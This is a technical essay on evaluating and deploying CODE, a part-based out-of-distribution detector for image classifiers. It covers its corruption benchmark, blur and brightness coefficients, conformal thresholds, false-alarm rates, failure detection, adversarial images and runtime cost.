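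Rotating an image by a larger angle does not always damage it more. A plate photographed from above looks the same at any angle, so a constant score is reasonable, but the benchmark would penalize it. The low coefficients for rotation therefore reflect the benchmark's assumption that damage increases with the angle as much as they reflect the quality of the detectors.

### The same blur with a different classifier

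One result in the preprint counts against pattern detectors. With a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, blurring the bird images raised the average score of four vanilla detectors, with a coefficient of +0.95, so blurred birds scored as more typical than sharp ones. The class-based detectors, CODE's predecessors, did no better, with coefficients of +0.95 for four per class and +1.00 for six.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then repeated the test with a VGG19, an older type of convolutional network. The coefficient for four vanilla detectors changed to −1.00, the correct value. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 83.6% and 83.0%, so the difference could not be predicted from their accuracy. The table shows coefficients for blur, which should be negative, and for brightness, which should be positive.

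| Score on CUB-200 | Blur, ResNet-50 | Blur, VGG19 | Brightness, ResNet-50 | Brightness, VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | −0.90 | −0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Energy | 0.61 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FNRD | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.31 | −0.98 |
| 4 vanilla detectors | 0.95 | −1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 detectors per class | 0.95 | −1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The energy score also changed sign for blur, while MSP barely moved. This may be because blur made the ResNet's feature vectors longer, which could raise both the energy score and the pattern detectors' dot products, whereas MSP does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Replacing the dot products with cosines would test this. The results also depended on the random starting weights. On Stanford Cars, the blur coefficient for four vanilla detectors averaged −0.25 over three initialisations, with a standard deviation of 0.60.

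Two classifiers are too few to tell whether the network design or the particular training run made the difference. Either way, a developer who sees CODE respond correctly to blur on one classifier can't assume that it will on another. The later CODE paper used only one classifier for each dataset, so its average of 0.75 doesn't reflect variation between classifiers for the same dataset. Xu-Darme and colleagues recommend testing several network designs.

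Part of the response to damage doesn't depend on training. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD test set, ran common detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so no image should have scored as more familiar than another. Yet the detectors tended to rate heavily blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while doing no better than chance at detecting new kinds of object. A correct response to blur is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses anything the classifier has learned.

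### When more blur is no longer more damage

The blur test is flawed because a 3 by 3 blur can't spread a pixel beyond its immediate neighbours, however large the standard deviation. Once all nine weights are nearly equal, raising the deviation changes almost nothing. The weight of the central pixel shows how quickly this happens at the levels used in the preprint.

| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
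| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of the central pixel | 100% | 98% | 62% | 34% | 20% | 13% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The limit is one ninth, or 11.1%. The images at deviations of 5 and 10 are practically identical, and those at 0 and 0.1 are identical after rounding, but the ranking treats each as a separate level of damage. Tiny, meaningless differences between them can therefore change the coefficient.

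The set of images seems to have largely determined the published blur coefficients, because detectors that work very differently have the same coefficient to two decimal places. On CIFAR-10, seven of the 14 detectors, including MSP, the energy score and CODE, have a coefficient of −0.88. On CIFAR-100, seven have a coefficient of −0.78.

The same blur is also much stronger on small images. Three pixels are about 9% of the width of a CIFAR image, but 1.3% of a 224-pixel ImageNet image and 0.7% of the 448-pixel bird photographs. A window that grew with the deviation and the image size would solve both problems.

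### An average says little about one image

Rank correlation ignores the size of a change. If a detector's average score falls with each increase in damage, from 0.52 on clean images to 0.50 on the most damaged ones, the coefficient is −1.0. But if individual scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the AUROC between the clean and the most damaged images is 56%, barely better than chance. Large test sets make such perfect coefficients easy to get, because the average over 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.001.

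The rank correlation can also be zero when every damaged set scores below the clean one. This happens if the mean scores at five levels, starting with the clean images, are 0.80, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. MSP's positive coefficient for noise therefore doesn't prove that noisy images scored higher than clean ones.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well detectors separate individual damaged images from ordinary ones. They used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The AUROC was 78.5% for MSP, 82.5% for the energy score, 84.9% for ViM and 85.0% for KNN. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of pictures of the same classes, no detector exceeded 59%. They did not test CODE, and its rank correlations don't show how well it would separate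 individual images.

CODE's benchmark also damages only familiar images, but a dirty lens blurs unfamiliar objects too. In *ICONIC-444*, a 2026 paper that introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, adding noise at five levels generally made it harder to separate ID from OOD images, though KNN improved at the two highest levels on the more distant OOD groups. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) found that blurring OOD images from two photo collections raised the Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate about fivefold, while the same kind of damage slightly lowered it on two other collections.

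### Should a detector flag a blurred bird?

If a classifier still recognises a slightly blurred sparrow, it arguably deserves to be trusted, and a score that falls because of the blur is defective. Full-spectrum OOD detection follows this view by requiring a detector to flag new kinds of object but accept known ones whose appearance has changed. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced the task because treating such images as OOD contradicts a central aim of machine learning, generalising beyond the training data. Its score, SEM, combines a measure of high-level features, which reflect both object and style, with a measure of low-level statistics, which reflect only style. The combination is meant to cancel out the style.

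Zhang and colleagues, who count a blurred photo of a dog as ID, also argue that if a system refuses to answer whenever its detector flags an image, needless flags discard correct answers. In their full-spectrum test, MOS, which trains the classifier with two levels of categories, had the smallest loss, with its near-OOD AUROC falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

An ostrich photograph from Yang and colleagues illustrates such a loss. The classifier's confidence in the right label was almost 100% for the original and still 98% after the researchers zoomed in. MSP still ranked the zoomed picture above 95% of their OOD images. ViM had ranked the original above 99% of those images, but it ranked the zoomed picture above only 62%.

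Detectors that do well on CODE's benchmark did even worse in their larger test, which compared damaged pictures of known objects with undamaged pictures of unknown ones across 13 networks. The AUROC was 55.5% for MSP, 46.4% for ViM and 39.7% for KNN. ViM and KNN therefore tended to rate the damaged pictures of known objects as more out-of-distribution than the undamaged pictures of unknown ones. CODE may share this weakness, since its score also falls with damage.

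Work from 2026 suggests that the problem remains. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), MSP had an average AUROC of 63.4% and the energy score 68.4% on an ImageNet benchmark with covariate shift. At the usual threshold, MSP accepted 85% of the OOD images and the energy score accepted 80%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its own method performed about as well as other activation-adjusting methods on full-spectrum ImageNet, and that ASH performed best. Liu and colleagues found that CoOD, their component-based detector, still worked well on familiar objects in altered styles. They think this is probably because it checks the arrangement of parts, which depends less on appearance. If they are right, adding such a check to CODE could make it more tolerant of harmless changes.

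Mondal and colleagues argue the opposite, that a detector should report covariate shift because it can make a network unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own figures partly support this. Their standard ImageNet classifier was right on 76% of ordinary test images but only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of the latter, including the 46% that the classifier mislabeled.

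The disagreement shrinks if the goal is to flag images the classifier gets wrong. When Yang and colleagues counted only correctly classified damaged images as ID and grouped the misclassified ones with the unknown objects, MSP reached an AUROC of 80.8%, ahead of ViM at 70.7% and KNN at 51.9%. MSP was the best of the nine detectors at this task, although its average on CODE's benchmark was middling.

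Xu-Darme and colleagues say they wanted to see how scores change with damage, not to find the point where a classifier fails. Damage level is a reasonable measure for that purpose, and using it requires no assumption about which errors matter. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) instead compared average OOD scores with classification error rates on 95 damaged versions of a dataset, covering 19 kinds of damage at five levels. By that measure, if darkening leaves a classifier's accuracy at 75% while noise cuts it to 30%, a good score should barely change with darkening and drop sharply with noise. CODE's benchmark gives its top rating to a score that falls steadily in both cases. Its designers could easily add classification error as a second measure, because the classifier already labels every damaged image in the test.

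## Using a pattern detector in a deployed system

A low trust score makes a system safer only if it leads to a different action. Suppose a wildlife camera takes the suspicious photograph from the earlier example. The classifier labels it "sparrow", but its CODE score is only 0.12. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags the image instead of recording a sparrow.

The right response to a flag depends on how much time is available. In a wildlife survey, the photograph can go into a queue for a biologist to review later with the list of missing patterns. A car or a landing aircraft can't wait for a person, so it needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down, relying on another sensor or breaking off the landing. False alarms matter even when nobody has to review them, because fallbacks carry their own risks. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

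### Setting the threshold from familiar images

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score some held-out ID images and choose the value that accepts 95% of them. Neither the classifier nor the pattern detectors must have been trained on these calibration images, since both may respond more strongly to their own training images.

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, turns this rule into a guarantee about false alarms. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply it to OOD scores. For a trust score $s$ and $n$ calibration images, the conformal p-value of a new image $x$ is

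$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images with } s(x_i) \le s(x)}{n + 1}$$

The system flags the image if $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate the developer will tolerate. With 999 calibration images and $\alpha$ = 5%, it flags every image that scores below the 50th lowest calibration score. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing among the lowest 50. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same kind of rule to set an OOD threshold for a robot.

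This argument holds regardless of how good the score is. A random score would also meet the guarantee, but it would catch only 5% of OOD images. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also explains that the method limits false alarms on clean data, but how well it catches outliers depends on the score.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that such guarantees are weak because a real system has only one calibration set. The false-alarm rate varies around 5% from set to set, following a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for 99 calibration images, 0.7 for 999 and 0.2 for 9,999. Novello and colleagues tested the theory on photographs of house numbers. They made 53 calibration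 sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. At a target of 10%, the measured rates varied much as the theory predicts.

A developer who needs more certainty about the false-alarm rate can lower the threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure that keeps the rate within the target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration images, a developer who wants to be 90% sure that the rate is at most 5% has to lower the threshold from the 50th lowest score to the 41st. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 4.1%, and the detector accepts somewhat more OOD images. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once, so a developer can compare several thresholds before choosing one. It also finds that stronger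 guarantees sometimes make outliers harder to detect.

None of these guarantees holds if the ID images themselves change. If the developer calibrates the wildlife camera in summer, snow may raise the false-alarm rate far above 5%. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each class separately. If one species makes up 2% of the photographs and the system flags half of those, that species adds only one percentage point to the overall rate. In video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so one unusual bird of a familiar species can cause hundreds of false alarms in a row, even if the long-run average is correct.

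### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 40%.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 9,445 | 555 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 555 alarms, and 495 of them (89%) are false. It also misses 40 OOD inputs. At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would spend more than four and a half hours to find 60 OOD images. The accepted images are somewhat safer, as the share of OOD inputs falls from 1% to 0.42%.

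The same detector's alarms are much more reliable where OOD inputs are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, it would raise 450 false alarms and 600 correct ones. The benchmark metrics AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, so the developer has to estimate that from the setting where the system will run.

An FPR95 of 40% may be optimistic. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, every detector attached to a supervised classifier had an FPR95 above 50%. The published results for that benchmark do not include CODE, so a developer would have to measure its FPR95 before estimating the workload.

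### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Users usually care more about whether an image is labelled correctly than about where it came from. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor, which rejects unsafe predictions during operation, should be judged by how many of the classifier's errors it catches. They test how well OOD detection serves as a proxy for this task.

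Their tests covered two networks and 27 OOD datasets, with new classes, blurred or brightened images, and deliberate attacks. First they simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels. Even with new classes, where every prediction on an OOD image is wrong by definition, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed the ID images that the classifier had mislabelled.

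The gap can be far wider in a deployed system with few OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of images. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a perfect OOD detector would catch 94% of such a classifier's errors. With 9,900 ID and 100 OOD images, as in the example above, the classifier would make about 624 errors on ID images and 100 on OOD images, and the perfect detector would catch only 14% of all these errors.

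OOD detection can also reject correct labels. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the images by a factor of two, accuracy fell from 94% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged all of these images would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one. An operator would still want to know about the drop in accuracy, and Guérin and colleagues mention that the rate of OOD inputs over time could reveal it. In the example above, a rise from 555 alarms a day to 900 would be worth investigating, even though most individual alarms are false.

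In a comparison of six real monitors, the ranking for OOD detection differed from the ranking for error detection, so a developer can't choose an error monitor from OOD results. A simple change improved one of the monitors, which records the range of feature values in the training set. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%. CODE could do something similar by computing each detector's mean and standard deviation only from correctly classified images, but nobody has reported trying this.

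Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reach a similar conclusion with a larger set of detectors and datasets, including microscope images and wildlife photographs. They measured the error rate among the accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets one wrong. If the mislabeled image has the lowest trust score, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four images are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, an average of 6%. If it has the highest score, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, an average of 52%. A more accurate classifier also does better on this measure, because it leaves fewer errors to detect.

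No published method tested beat MSP across the whole range of changes from the training data. OOD methods did best when the new classes looked very different from that data, and lost their advantage when the changes were subtler. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the Mahalanobis distance had an average error rate of 22.2% on test images mixed with Tiny ImageNet, compared with 25.5% for MSP. On unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, its error rate was 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for MSP.

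MSP can look worse than it is because of rounding. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many top probabilities to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, switching the transformer to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect labels from 85.9% to 94.9%. A developer should make this correction before deciding that CODE is better than MSP. CODE is probably less sensitive to rounding because it uses probabilities only as weights, and a tiny change in a weight hardly changes the score.

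CODE's designers did not test it on failure detection. A developer can run this test using only labelled ID images, and should run MSP on the same images for comparison. If MSP catches more errors, CODE may still be worth keeping as a second check for unfamiliar objects.

### Does a score from the classifier's own features ask the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this.

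A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

CODE would probably struggle here too. If the network computes nearly the same vectors for a dog's ear and a cat's ear, a detector for cat ears will respond to both. The user would then see a picture of a dog next to a list of cat patterns, all marked as present. A fault in the features can affect the label, the score and the explanation together, so CODE is not an independent check on the classifier.

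To estimate how much error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, although ordinary detectors have no access to the OOD images. The classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points below a perfect score. Choosing the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the choice required OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

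The usual remedies helped only partly:

- Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.
- Adding an "other" class worked when the test objects resembled the training examples of that class. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice.

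Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong for CODE. Their linear test used the features after pooling, but CODE searches the feature map before pooling, which may still contain details that averaging removes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives some indirect support for this. Among the detectors it tested on models like CLIP, only one also compared individual image patches with the class names, and it came first on four of the eight models. Searching before pooling doesn't help in the cat-and-dog case, where training hardly required the network to learn the difference in any layer.

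One reply is that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 32.6% on a set of scanned documents to a class labelled OOD that was also in the training data. The detector had correctly treated it as familiar. After he removed the class and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. But the problem that Li and colleagues describe remained. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier that had seen the OOD labels separated OOD from in-distribution data with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran presents his result as complementary to theirs.

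CODE's score can sometimes help detect unfamiliar objects, as the results for birds against cars show, even though it doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly. A developer can conclude from a high score only that the image contains features the network associates with the label, and an unfamiliar object can have those too. Training CODE's pattern detectors on a second network that learned from different data could make the check more independent, but the system would then have to run two networks, and the second would also fail on some images.

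### Images altered on purpose

Attackers can make small changes to an image that cause a classifier to give a confident wrong label. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that OOD detectors have difficulty detecting such images, and that benchmarks such as OpenOOD test only natural changes and damage. A good OpenOOD result therefore doesn't show that a detector will catch these attacks.

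There seems to be no published test of CODE's score, or of any other part-based OOD score, against deliberate attacks. The closest evidence is Hoffmann and colleagues' attack on ProtoPNet, which moved a match for a bird's head to its stomach without visibly changing the picture. The attack targeted a prototype classifier's explanation rather than an OOD score, but it shows that how a network recognises a part can be manipulated. CODE's score depends on the same kind of features, so an attacker who knows the system could try to change the label and the patterns together. An attacker could also try to cause false alarms, which would waste reviewers' time or trigger the fallback. Where attacks are a realistic threat, a developer should not count CODE as a defence until it has been tested against attacks designed for it.

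### What it costs to run

CODE needs little extra computation to score an image, because the classifier has already computed the feature map. With 1,000 classes, four detectors per class and a 7 by 7 grid of 2,048 numbers per cell, scoring takes about 400 million multiplications. A ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion to process the image, so scoring adds about 10%. A developer could reduce this by running only the detectors of the ten most probable classes, which changes the score very little when the other classes have almost no probability. Xu-Darme and colleagues didn't publish inference times, and actual speed also depends on memory and hardware.

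Highlighting the patterns takes much more computation. SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies needs ten further runs of the network, plus up to 40 backward passes for four patterns. It makes sense to highlight patterns only for flagged images, and only if a person will look at the results. CODE should therefore suit live video much better than CoOD, which processes at most 1.5 images per second.

### Safety guidance and field trials

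ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers measures during operation as well as development and testing. In its guidance for aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects a system to monitor whether inputs stay within its operational design domain and to inform users when they don't. Neither the specification nor the guidance prescribes a particular detector.

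A list of present and absent patterns could be most useful for informing users. A biologist can do more with "Three of four sparrow patterns missing" than with an alarm alone. The same lists could help engineers sort recorded alarms, for example by showing that the detector has found no patterns in one camera's images since its lens fogged up. The list can't establish by itself whether an input is inside the operational design domain, which covers more than the visible parts of an object. For example, a wing pattern may be missing because of fog, because a leaf is in front of the bird, or because the animal has no wings.

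There also seems to be no published field trial of CODE or any other part-based OOD detector. A low-risk first trial would run CODE alongside an existing system and record CODE's scores without acting on them. People would then check all the flagged images and a random sample of the accepted ones. The sample has to be large because missed OOD inputs are rare. In the example with 10,000 inputs, checking 1,000 accepted images would reveal only about four missed OOD inputs.
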